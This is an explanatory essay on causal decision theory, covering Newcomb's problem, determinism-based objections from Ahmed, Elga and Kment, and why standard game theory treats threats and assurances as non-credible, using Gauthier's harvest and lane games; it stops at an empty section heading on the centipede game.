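# Free choice at the point of action in causal decision theory, and what it implies for threats, promises and bargaining

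## What does it mean to choose freely at the point of action?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one with the best expected causal consequences. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. It is the prevailing view among those who distinguish it from its main rival, evidential decision theory.

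CDT assesses an act at the point of action, when an agent selects one of the acts then physically available. Someone who has made a promise or a threat therefore faces a fresh choice when the time comes to carry it out. She can no longer change what she said, and only what happens from then on counts for or against an option. Standard game theory treats players in much the same way. This is a problem for anyone who wants others to rely on her word. If keeping a promise or carrying out a threat would leave her worse off, a rational person seems to have good reason to drop it when the time comes, and others can work this out beforehand. How much of this follows depends on what "free choice" at the point of action includes.

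### Expected utility and the causal formula

Studying for an exam makes passing more likely, but a student who ignores this might reason that he will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he shouldn't study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses this example to show the need for a better rule, which is to compare the expected utilities of the available acts. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act.

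Suppose that passing is worth 10 to him, that the effort of studying lowers his utility by 2, and that his chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6. Not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he should study.

The phrase "the probability of passing if he studies" is ambiguous. It could mean the probability of passing given the information that he studies, which is an ordinary conditional probability, or it could mean how likely studying is to cause a pass. The two probabilities are the same for the student, but they can differ in other cases. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, uses the conditional probability,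 while CDT uses the causal one.

The standard way of writing the causal version comes from the philosopher David Lewis (1981), in *Causal decision theory*:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(AK), summed over every K

Here A is an act and each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. P(K) is the probability she gives to that account, and V(AK) is the value to her of doing A if K is true. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Lewis first assigns values to complete possible worlds. The value of a less specific proposition is the average value of the worlds where it holds, weighted by each world's probability given that proposition.

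The student's case fits this form with three hypotheses: he passes whatever he does (probability 0.3), he passes only if he studies (0.5), or he fails whatever he does (0.2). Studying gets 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6, and not studying gets 0.3 × 10 = 3, as before. But the probabilities no longer contain the troublesome "if". The Ks now contain all the information about what causes what, and the agent uses the same P(K) whichever act she is evaluating.

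Other founders of the theory formulated it differently. Robert Stalnaker, and later Allan Gibbard and William Harper, weighted outcomes by the probability of statements of the form "if I were to do A, this would result". Brian Skyrms took the Ks to describe the factors the agent can't influence at the time of decision. Gallow shows that these versions give the same answers under fairly mild assumptions, so what follows doesn't depend on which one is used.

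### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that divides the two theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent who knows the full setup can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected her to take both.

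| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever choice people make, and that utility equals dollars. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence about the prediction. For her, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs she would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05 per cent.

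A causal decision theorist notes that the opaque box is already full or already empty. The two dependency hypotheses that matter are that it is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. Let q be her probability that it is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of q, so she takes both.

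Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer gave up $1,000 she could have had. They stand by this even if the predictor never errs, because the one-boxer, though certain of her million, would still have had more by taking both boxes. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree over whether to hold the prediction fixed while the agent compares her options.

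### Three claims inside one assumption

In *Causal decision theories*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a method for the causal calculation in which you imagine the universe as it will already be when you physically act, change only the act, and run the laws of physics forward to see what happens. This method combines three claims, called openness, independence and forward-looking evaluation here (the names are this text's own). A person could accept or reject each one separately. Together they make up the free choice assumption.

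Openness is the claim that the agent can choose every available act, whatever her earlier intentions and her dispositions. (A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation.) Suppose someone hears of Newcomb's problem years in advance and trains herself into a firm disposition to take one box. The predictor detects it and puts in the million. If openness holds, she can still take both boxes when she faces them, and it makes sense to ask whether she should. Causal decision theorists can then say, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that she was rational to cultivate the disposition but that the act it leads to is irrational. If the training has removed the option of taking both, there is no choice left to assess. Bolting the transparent box to the floor would have the same effect. The bolt is a commitment device, meaning anything that removes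 or penalises later options and so changes what the agent will do. Openness implies that an intention or a disposition does not remove options as the bolt does.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier defends keeping costly assurances by appeal to the agent's own aims, but he also accepts openness. He argues that rationality governs how a person chooses among the things she can do, without reducing what she can do. His test for whether a rational person can do something is whether a good enough reason to do it would, or at least might, lead her to do it.

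On a common view, an option is something the agent can adopt at will, immediately. The plan "accept help now and repay it in a fortnight" is therefore not an option. She can accept the help today, but she can only repay it when the fortnight is up, and she will choose again then.

Under independence, the agent holds predictions already made and other players' strategies fixed across all her options while she compares them. This matters most plainly in Newcomb's problem, where taking two boxes is better by $1,000 if the forecast is held fixed, but taking one box is far better if the forecast varies with the act. Outside such puzzles, independence looks like common sense. A woman at the edge of a cliff should not reason that, since she is not the sort of person to jump without a parachute, she would be wearing one if she jumped. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*,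 describes the asymmetry behind this. If he had been typing different words today, tomorrow would plainly be different too, but nothing clear and uncontroversial follows about how yesterday would have been. This holds for typing but is less decisive for Newcomb's problem, where the reliable link between today's choice and yesterday's forecast gives critics something definite to say about yesterday.

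Forward-looking evaluation is the claim that an agent should judge an act only by what follows from it, given all that she now knows. *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (Baczyk and Fourny, 2021) gives an example in which Alice, a baker, decides whether to give Bob a loaf, and Bob then decides whether to pay. We can add that Alice handed over the loaf solely because Bob promised to pay, with no insight into his character, and would have done the same for anybody. Neither openness nor independence is then in dispute, because Bob can pay or not pay, and Alice's generosity did not track his choice. The remaining question is whether his promise is itself a reason to pay, now that he keeps the loaf either way. On a strictly forward-looking view, it gives him a reason only if breaking it will have effects that he minds.

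Forward-looking evaluation allows Bob to care about other people and about things besides money. Decision theorists want an outcome to include everything that matters to the agent, so if Bob hates to be a cheat, not paying has a bad outcome for him and V should reflect that. The dispute is about people for whom not paying still has the higher value after all such feelings are counted.

Each claim corresponds to a part of the formula. Openness determines which acts are listed as As. Independence means that P(K) is the same for every act. Forward-looking evaluation means that the agent ranks acts by U(A), using her probabilities at the point of action, rather than by the merits of a plan she made earlier.

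Authors often conflate these claims, or use the phrase "free choice" for just one of them. Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, notes that the literature often uses "free will" or "free choice" for what this report calls independence. He calls it "strong free choice" and contrasts it with a weaker freedom, on which the agent could have acted otherwise but others may still predict her perfectly. Baczyk and Fourny define both kinds. A choice is free in the "Nashian" sense if everything it could not have influenced would have been the same had the choice been different. It is free in the "non-Nashian" sense if, for every option, there is some possible history in which the agent takes it. This weaker definition is close to openness but requires slightly less, because the agent may have had different intentions all along in the history where she takes the other option.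 Neither definition addresses forward-looking evaluation. So a theorist who says he has given up free choice may have given up only independence, while Gauthier, who objects to what he calls the "relentlessly forward-looking" character of orthodox deliberation, need not deny that the agent could do otherwise.

### Trees, strategies and equilibrium

Threats and promises involve at least two people, so discussing them requires some terms from game theory, the study of choices in which each person's result depends on what others do. When players move in turn, theorists draw their choices as a game tree. One player chooses at each branching point, and each branch is an act she can take there. Every path ends in an outcome, which gives each player a number called a payoff. The bread story has two branching points, Alice's and then Bob's, and three outcomes: no loaf, a loaf with payment, and a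 loaf without payment.

A strategy is a plan that specifies a player's choice at every point where she might have to move, including points that the actual play never reaches. "Pay if Alice gives me the loaf" is a strategy for Bob even if Alice keeps her bread. The unreached points matter because a threat that works is a plan for a situation that does not arise.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Baczyk and Fourny use, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0, while mutual cooperation is not, because either player could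 switch alone and get 3 instead of 2.

The word "alone" implies independence. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) define this to mean that in the closest situation in which one player switches strategy, everyone else's strategies and beliefs stay the same. Suppose the two prisoners are psychological twins who think alike and know it. Each could then treat her own cooperation as strong evidence that the other will cooperate, and compare 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, instead of holding the other's choice fixed and comparing 3 with 2 and 1 with 0. CDT does not allow this use of the evidence, because neither twin's act has any effect on the other's. The twins are in a Newcomb problem in which each acts as the other's predictor.

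Alice treats Bob's strategy as fixed, but what he does can still depend on what she does. If his strategy is to pay for any loaf he receives, then he pays when Alice gives him one and does not when she keeps it. She can take this into account without violating independence, but she may not suppose that Bob would have had a different strategy had she acted differently. For games with turns, theorists usually add a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which the strategies must also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be reached and played as a game of its own.

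### The harvest game and the lane game

Gauthier tells two stories about neighbouring farmers, the first adapted from David Hume. In both, the farmer who moves second makes the declaration, which is an assurance in the harvest game and a threat in the lane game.

In the harvest game, the second mover's crops will be ready next week and the first mover's a week later. Both farmers do better harvesting together than alone. The first mover decides whether to help the second with her harvest. If he does, she then decides whether to help with his. Gauthier removes her usual reasons for returning the help. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she will never need her neighbours' good opinion again, and she does not care how this neighbour fares.

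In the lane game, a long lane joins two farms to the public road, and the first mover's farm is at the far end. The two have always shared the upkeep of the stretch they both use. The first mover is thinking of stopping because he expects the second mover, who needs that stretch anyway, to maintain it alone. If he stops, she decides whether to maintain it alone or let it fall into disrepair.

| Game | What happens | First mover | Second mover |
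|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | First mover does not help | 1 | 0 |
| Harvest | First mover helps, second mover returns the help | 3 | 2 |
| Harvest | First mover helps, second mover does not return it | 0 | 3 |
| Lane | First mover continues to share the upkeep | 2 | 3 |
| Lane | First mover ceases, second mover maintains the lane alone | 3 | 2 |
| Lane | First mover ceases, second mover refuses | 0 | 0 |

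The numbers are illustrative. They keep Gauthier's rankings of the outcomes, and they already include everything that the farmers care about.

In the harvest example, the first mover gets 1 if he stays at home, 3 if he helps and she returns the help, and 0 if he helps and she does not. Helping is therefore worthwhile for him only if he thinks the chance that she will return it is more than one in three. The second mover would like to give him an assurance, which is a declared intention to return a benefit even though returning it leaves one worse off. She ends up with at least 2 if he believes her, and 0 if he doesn't and she harvests alone. She prefers the whole exchange, including returning the help, to no exchange. Gauthier, whose question is about rationality, prefers the word "assurance" to "promise" because he wants something firmer than a bare statement of intention but without the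 moral weight of a promise.

In the lane game, the second mover would like to announce that she will refuse to take over the work if the first mover stops. She gets 3 if he believes her and carries on, but at most 2 if he ignores her and stops. He gets 2 by carrying on, 3 if he stops and she takes over, and 0 if he stops and she lets the lane go. He therefore does better to carry on if he thinks the chance of her refusing is more than one in three.

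Her announcement is a threat in the sense that it declares an intention to do something that would leave both sides worse off if the other does not comply. Refusing would leave her worse off by 2, the difference between maintaining the lane alone and having no usable lane. By contrast, a farmer who says she will not help with her neighbour's harvest unless he helps with hers is not making a threat, on Gauthier's account, because withholding her help would not leave her worse off.

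Gauthier rules out lying as a way to be believed by supposing that the first mover is a good judge of sincerity and the second mover a poor deceiver. He grants that insincere assurances sometimes work, but he is interested in the cases, common enough in his view, where they don't. A threat or an assurance is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out when the time came. Somebody might believe one that isn't credible, through ignorance or bad reasoning, but neither farmer can count on that from a neighbour who knows the payoffs and can think them through.

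The assurance also leaves its maker with a decision when it succeeds, whereas the threat does not. If the assurance works, the first mover has spent a day in his neighbour's field, and she has to decide whether to spend one in his. If the threat works, the first mover goes on sharing the upkeep, and she has nothing to carry out. She has to decide whether to carry out the threat, at a loss to herself, only if it fails.

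## Does causal decision theory need free will?

Openness, the claim that an agent can choose any available act regardless of what she intended earlier, sounds like a claim about free will. If the laws of nature and yesterday's state of the world already settle what she will do today, only one act seems to be available to her. Whether that matters depends on how much freedom CDT requires. It might require that nothing in the past settles her act, or only that its calculations ignore whatever caused the act, or only that she deliberate without trying to predict her own choice.

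### Real alternatives

List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues that decision theory requires agents to have real alternatives. By free will he means that a person acts on goals and beliefs, has more than one possible course of action, and controls what she does through her own mental states. His argument rests mainly on the second condition. Decision theory picks out some of the branches in a decision tree as rational. If only one branch were possible, recommending it would be trivial, and recommending any other would tell the agent to do something she can't do, which conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

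List thinks descriptive work has the same problem. Economists record what a person takes from each menu, such as the apple when offered an apple and a banana. If she had no real alternative, they would have to record that she took the apple when somebody falsely believed the banana was possible too. The data would then include mistaken beliefs as well as behaviour. List argues that we have provisional reason to believe in these alternatives, just as physicists believe in gravity because their best explanations need it.

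The economist Itzhak Gilboa sees a contradiction here. A rational person learns from experience what she tends to choose, so when she compares her options, she has to treat some acts as possible even though she knows she won't perform them. List replies that he doesn't drink alcohol and that anyone who knows him can predict his order in a bar, yet he could still order a beer. The prediction relies on his preferences, so it implies that ordering the beer would be irrational for him, not impossible.

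This argument convincingly shows that a theory of choice needs more than one option. It is less clear that every option must be possible given the whole past and the laws of nature. A compatibilist, who thinks that freedom and determinism can both hold, could count an act as an option if the agent would perform it if they decided to. List deliberately avoids such weaker definitions, but he also holds that the sciences of human behaviour, rather than physics, should settle whether people have alternatives. His argument applies to evidential decision theory as much as to CDT.

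### The act as an intervention

When a causal decision theorist supposes that she performs an act, she adjusts her credences (her degrees of belief) only for what the act would cause. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, notes that the computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses such suppositions with causal models, which are graphs with arrows from each cause to its direct effects. To model an intervention on a variable, Pearl sets its value from outside and deletes every arrow into it. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's disposition to both the prediction and her choice. Once the arrow into the choice is deleted, the choice is no longer evidence about the disposition, and so not about the prediction either. The probability that the opaque box is full is then the same for both options, as independence requires.

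On an interventionist reading, CDT can delete the causal arrow into a choice without requiring the choice to be uncaused. As Gallow points out, interventionist versions of CDT stipulate that everything stays fixed except the choice and what it influences. An engineer can work out what opening a valve would do without asking who will open it or why. In the same way, an agent can believe that her upbringing will cause her choice and still ignore that influence when she compares her options. But the deletion has to be harmless, which is doubtful when the payoffs depend on the causes she has ignored.

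### Credences about one's own acts

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi understood an agent's freedom in terms of her own point of view. They held that a deliberator should assign no probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. One argument is that bets can't measure such probabilities. If someone offers you a bet on whether you will go to the cinema tonight, you can win it by going, so the odds you accept show how much you would mind going. Levi added that a person who is sure she won't perform an act can't treat it as one of her options.

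James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, replies that the betting argument shows only that bets are a poor way to measure these credences, which the agent may still have. He also argues that a deliberator's beliefs about her own acts can go beyond what her earlier evidence supports, because deciding to go to the cinema, for example, is itself a good reason for her to believe that she will go.

CDT seems to need credences about the agent's own acts, at least in problems with predictors. The formula contains P(K) but no probability for the act. In Newcomb's problem, P(K) is given by q, the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Let p be her credence that she will take only that box. If she thinks the predictor is 99 per cent reliable either way, then q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). Any value of q fixes a value of p, so if she may not have a credence about her act, she can't have one about the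 box either.

This doesn't affect CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, which is the same at every value of q. But it does matter in a case from Gibbard and Harper that Fusco discusses, where CDT's advice changes with what you think you are about to do. Death has an appointment book, written weeks ago, that almost infallibly names the city where you will be. You must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and you survive only if you avoid the city the book names. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If you are 60 per cent confident that the book names Damascus, going there is worth 4 and going to Aleppo is worth 6. So you set out for Aleppo, and become more confident that the book names Aleppo. Once you are 90 per cent sure of that, Aleppo is worth 1 and Damascus 9, so CDT now recommends Damascus.

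### Ahmed's bet on the past

Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2013) turns determinism into a betting problem, and Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a simple version. You are certain that determinism is true and that you can't influence the past or the laws of nature. You have to either raise your arm or keep it down, and either way you take a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, makes it necessary that you keep your arm down.

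| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

Let p now be your credence in P. Because your act does not influence P, CDT uses the same p for both options. Raising your arm is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, so raising it is better by $9 whatever p is. Yet you know that if you raise your arm, P is false and you lose $1, and if you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. CDT therefore recommends a bet you are certain to lose over one you are certain to win, and Ahmed concludes that this refutes CDT.

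Defenders of two-boxing usually argue that each one-boxer gave up $1,000 she could have had. That argument is harder to adapt to Ahmed's case. All four outcomes in Newcomb's table can occur if the predictor can make mistakes, but under determinism the $10 win and the $10 loss in Ahmed's table can't occur, and the causal argument for raising your arm depends on both.

Those two outcomes enter the calculation through the usual account of sentences beginning "if I were to". On Lewis's view, the closest world in which you act differently has the same past as ours until just before the act, when a small violation of our laws occurs. Some philosophers instead keep the laws and let the past differ slightly. This gives the right answer in Ahmed's bet, but Kment shows that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. He rewords P so that it concerns the past as it actually was, combined with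 whatever the laws are. If the laws stay fixed when you suppose a different act, so does the truth of the reworded P, and CDT again recommends raising your arm.

### Elga's dilemma

The trouble extends beyond one account of counterfactuals. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) considers two cases. In the first, you care only about speaking the truth, you are confident that a certain deterministic theory is true, and someone asks you whether it is. In the second, you face a problem with the structure of Newcomb's. Causal decision theorists want to say that you must answer yes in the first case and take both boxes in the second, but Elga proves that a wide class of decision theories can't give both verdicts.

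Call the theory D, and let H be the proposition that the past was one from which D entails that you raise your hand. In the bet on the theory, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. In the Newcomb bet, you receive a large sum m if H is true, whatever you do, and a small extra sum t if you keep your hand down. The causal decision theorist wants to raise her hand in the bet on the theory and keep it down in the Newcomb bet.

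Suppose first that you raise your hand. Let a be the probability, on that supposition, that H and D are both true, and b the probability that H is true and D false. D can't be true with H false, since you would then have kept your hand down. Now suppose that you keep it down. Let d be the probability that H is true and D false, and f the probability that both are false. H and D can't both be true in this case. The proof, as Fusco sets it out, then takes three steps:

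- Raising your hand is better in the bet on the theory only if a > d + f.
- In the Newcomb bet, raising it is worth m(a + b) and keeping it down is worth md + t. Keeping it down is better for every t, however small, only if a + b ≤ d.
- Together these give d + f < a ≤ d − b, so b + f would have to be less than zero, which is impossible for probabilities.

For example, if a is 0.9, the Newcomb bet requires d to be at least 0.9. When you suppose that you keep your hand down, you must then be at least 90 per cent sure that the theory is false, so keeping it down looks at least as good a bet as raising it. The proof covers every decision theory that evaluates an act by the credences you have when you suppose that you perform it. Elga concludes that causal decision theorists must answer no to one of his questions or give up theories of this kind.

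### Replies on behalf of CDT

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it settles the matter, because an agent's credences can change while she deliberates. In her example, a predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go there. You start 75 per cent confident that you will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. On Skyrms's account of deliberation, you become more confident that you will choose the act that looks better, recalculate, and end up certain that you will stay.

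Suppose you face a different predictor, with the same initial credences. She has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and you can collect a further $5 only by going to Secaucus. Going is better by $5 whatever your credences, so you end up certain that you will go. You therefore act on different credences in the two problems, although you started with the same ones. Fusco says the same of Elga's bets. No single set of credences supports both of the verdicts that causal decision theorists want, but an agent can start from one set and reach both verdicts. If an agent faces both bets at once, their payoffs combine into a new problem, in which keeping her hand down is no longer sure to be better unless t exceeds the prize for being right about D.

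This reply requires the agent to have credences about her own acts and be able to change them at will, which Spohn and Levi would not grant. Fusco accepts that if an agent can't do this, there is reason to doubt that she faces a decision. The reply also doesn't help with Ahmed's bet if the agent uses the same credence in P for both acts, because raising the arm is then better by $9 however her credences change.

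Joyce takes a harder line, arguing that if determinism holds, one of your apparent options is impossible and you aren't really choosing, so you should consider only the cases in which determinism is false. Kment answers with another bet, in which you are nearly certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong. Betting against it pays $1 if you are right and costs you $1,000,000 if you are wrong. Under Joyce's rule, you should bet against determinism to win $1, which is very hard to accept.

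Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep the counterfactual formula but leave out any outcome that the agent is certain could follow the act only if a law of nature were broken. In Ahmed's bet this removes the $10 win and the $10 loss, and keeping your arm down comes out best. Kment replies by adding a coin, tossed yesterday, with a 60 per cent chance of tails. Raising your arm now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. You could now win or lose with either act without breaking a law, so no outcome is left out. If p is your probability that P is true, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.6p for raising your arm and 0.6p for keeping it down, so it favours raising it. But you know that P is false if you raise your arm and true if you keep it down, so your chance of winning is 40 per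 cent if you raise it and 60 per cent if you don't.

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren offer further repairs for bets on the laws. One repair allows "impossible worlds", where the past and the laws stay as they are but the agent acts differently anyway. Kment argues that this doesn't help with the coin.

Gallow, who also defends a counterfactual version of CDT, rejects both "had you done otherwise, the past would have been different" and "had you done otherwise, the laws would have been broken" when they are read causally. Causal counterfactuals by definition hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence, so accepting either statement would imply that you influence the past or the laws. This is a consistent account of what "causal" means in CDT, but it doesn't show that an agent who is sure of determinism should take the bet that she expects to lose.

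### Kment's combination of the two theories

Kment's own proposal starts from a principle that causal decision theorists should like. If you are certain of some fact and certain that your decision doesn't affect it, you should remain certain of it whichever act you suppose you perform. In Ahmed's bet, you are certain that P is true if and only if you keep your arm down, and that this connection follows from facts you can't influence. Standard CDT violates the principle by giving weight to outcomes in which the connection fails.

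His remedy is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that the decision doesn't affect. The resulting value is a weighted average:

U(A) = w · (evidential value of A if those facts determine the act) + (1 − w) · (causal value of A if they don't)

The weight w is the agent's credence that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, given that A is compatible with them. In Ahmed's bet, w is 1, so raising her arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should take one box if she is certain of determinism and both if she is certain that nothing determines her act.

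In the cases in between, even a small w can favour taking one box. Suppose that the predictor is 99 per cent reliable and that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. On Kment's proposal, taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both $11,000 if the unaffected facts determine the act. If they don't, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher value once w exceeds about 0.001. If the two choices are equally likely under determinism, a credence in determinism of just over 0.2 per cent is enough. Few people are that sure that determinism is false, so on these figures nearly everyone who accepts the proposal should take one box.

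Kment's theory also gives the causal answer if you are certain that the past fixes a 99.99 per cent chance of your act without determining it, but switches abruptly to the evidential values if you become certain that the past does determine it. Kment replies that the relevant credence is your credence that the box is full, given that the act is compatible with the unaffected facts, and that this credence does jump. This explains the discontinuity, but may not reassure people who find it implausible that so much should depend on the last hundredth of a per cent.

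### Openness and independence under determinism

Kment takes no position on whether a person whose act is determined is free. For him, determinism matters because it affects how she should calculate. This separates two disputes that are easy to confuse. List's argument and Joyce's doubts about determinism concern openness, which a determinist can accept on the weaker readings of an option. Ahmed's and Elga's bets challenge independence, because their payoffs depend on facts that the agent can't influence but believes vary with her act.

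None of these arguments applies to forward-looking evaluation. In the harvest game, suppose the first mover has already helped and the second mover knows it. The second mover gets 2 if she returns the help and 3 if she doesn't, and no unknown fact about the past or the laws affects either number. Each act's evidential value therefore equals its causal value, and any weighted average of the two is the same number. Under each of these theories, she should not return the help, whatever she believes about determinism.

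## Why does standard game theory treat most threats as empty?

Game theorists usually solve games with turns by backward induction. They start with the last choice, work out what a rational player would do there, and take that as given when analyzing the choice before it. In the harvest game, the last choice comes after the first mover has helped. The second mover gets 3 if she keeps her day to herself and 2 if she returns the help, so she doesn't return it. The first mover can predict this, so he stays at home, which gives him 1 instead of 0. The second mover then gets 0, although the full exchange would have given him 3 and her 2.

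In the lane game, the second mover chooses last, after the first mover has stopped sharing the upkeep. She gets 2 by maintaining the lane alone and 0 by refusing, so she maintains it. The first mover expects this, so he stops, because stopping gets him 3 and carrying on gets him 2. She may have warned him that she would refuse, but he ignores the warning because it changes none of the payoffs. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, applies the same kind of analysis to nuisance suits, meritless lawsuits that people bring in the hope of a settlement. If a trial would cost the plaintiff more than she could expect to win, the defendant has no reason to pay her to drop the case.

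### An equilibrium that rests on a threat

Backward induction is stricter than Nash's test. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, makes independence an explicit part of Nash's test by requiring that no player can do better by switching strategy "if the strategies of all other players are held fixed". To apply the test to the lane game, we need a table of strategies, with his payoff first in each cell.

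| | She maintains the lane if he stops | She refuses if he stops |
|---|---|---|
| He continues | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| He stops | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two cells pass the test. In one, the backward induction solution, he stops and she maintains the lane. In the other, he continues and she plans to refuse if he stops. Given her plan, stopping would lower his payoff from 2 to 0. Since he continues, she gets 3 whatever she plans, so she can't gain by switching, and the threat doesn't lower her payoff as long as he believes it.

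The harvest game has no equilibrium of this kind. If he helps, she is better off by 1 if she doesn't return the help, so no equilibrium includes any help. Nash's test therefore rules out the assurance but not the threat, because the assurance is the only one she has to carry out if it works.

Rosenthal gives a starker example of an equilibrium that depends on a threat. Player 1 can take x dollars or pass the decision to Player 2, who then chooses either nothing for both players or $1 million for Player 1 and $1 for herself. For any x above zero, even one cent, there is a Nash equilibrium in which Player 1 takes the x dollars because Player 2's strategy is to leave them both with nothing. Rosenthal interprets this as Player 1 believing a threat, possibly an unspoken one, and notes that he could believe it only if Player 2 might not be maximising her utility.

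Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection to exclude such equilibria. Selten (1975) explains in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that he wanted to stop an equilibrium from prescribing non-equilibrium behaviour in parts of the game that play never reaches. After the first mover stops, the rest of the lane game is a small game with one player and one choice. Refusing is not an equilibrium of that game, since she gains 2 by maintaining the lane, so the threat equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

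The test relies on the other two parts of the free choice assumption. It allows her to choose either act after he stops, even though her strategy was to refuse (openness), and it compares the acts only by the payoffs that follow from them (forward-looking evaluation).

### One player as several agents

Selten thought that subgame perfection left some difficulties about unreached parts of a game unsolved, so he proposed a stricter concept. He also argued that the normal form, a table of strategies and payoffs like the one above, is unsuitable because subgame perfection can't be detected in it, since the table doesn't show who moves first. He replaced it with the "agent normal form", in which a separate agent with the player's payoffs chooses at each of that player's decision points.

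Suppose that the second mover in the lane game also decides, in spring, whether to announce her threat, and that the first mover decides in summer whether to stop. In the agent normal form, one agent makes the announcement and another decides in autumn whether to refuse. The spring agent would like her neighbour to expect a refusal, but she can't choose whether to refuse. For the autumn agent, the announcement is somebody else's act. She can refuse or not, and she compares the two options by what each will bring from then on.

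The agent normal form thus builds in openness and forward-looking evaluation more plainly than anything else in standard game theory. It also extends independence to a single person's choices over time, because each agent holds fixed what the player's other agents do, just as she holds fixed the other players' strategies. A farmer who resolves in spring to refuse in autumn might object that she made one plan and is still the person who made it, but the agent normal form cannot represent the difference between one person following a plan and separate agents choosing in turn.

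The division into agents doesn't remove the threat by itself. In the original lane game each farmer chooses only once, so the agent normal form is the same table as before, and the threat is still part of a Nash equilibrium. The threat is excluded by the added requirement that her choice be optimal even at points that play never reaches. Planning to refuse leaves her expected payoff unchanged only if she is certain that he will continue. If there is a 1 per cent chance that he will stop by mistake, the plan lowers her expected payoff by 0.02.

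### Why evidential decision theory gives the same verdict

Since CDT and evidential decision theory disagree about independence, one might expect an evidential decision theorist to be better at making threats. At the last move she isn't. Her formula differs from Lewis's only in replacing P(K) with the probability of K given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(K given A) · V(AK), summed over every K

As in the harvest game, the two formulas agree once she has seen the first mover's choice, because her act then gives no evidence about anything unknown that affects her payoffs. Maintaining the lane is worth 2 and refusing is worth 0 on either formula. This is true even if he stopped because he had predicted, with 99 per cent accuracy, that she would give in. Refusing would show that he had made a rare mistake, but he would still have stopped.

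In games with turns, then, given that she is free to choose either act, the threat is empty because she judges each act by its future consequences. Someone who thinks she should refuse needs a reason other than the consequences of refusing now, such as the benefit she could have expected from being the kind of person who refuses.

When players choose simultaneously, the standard analysis relies on each player treating the other's choice as independent of her own. In a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, let r be the probability that the other twin acts as you do, whichever act you choose. For an evidential decision theorist, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r, so she cooperates if r is above 0.75. A causal decision theorist holds the other twin's choice fixed, so she finds defecting better by 1 for any value of r.

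Now suppose the twins move in turn, and the second sees what the first has done. Defecting gets her 3 rather than 2 if he cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if he defected, so she defects under both theories, however alike the twins are. If the first twin knows this, he can't treat his own cooperation as evidence that she will cooperate, and he defects too.

### The centipede game

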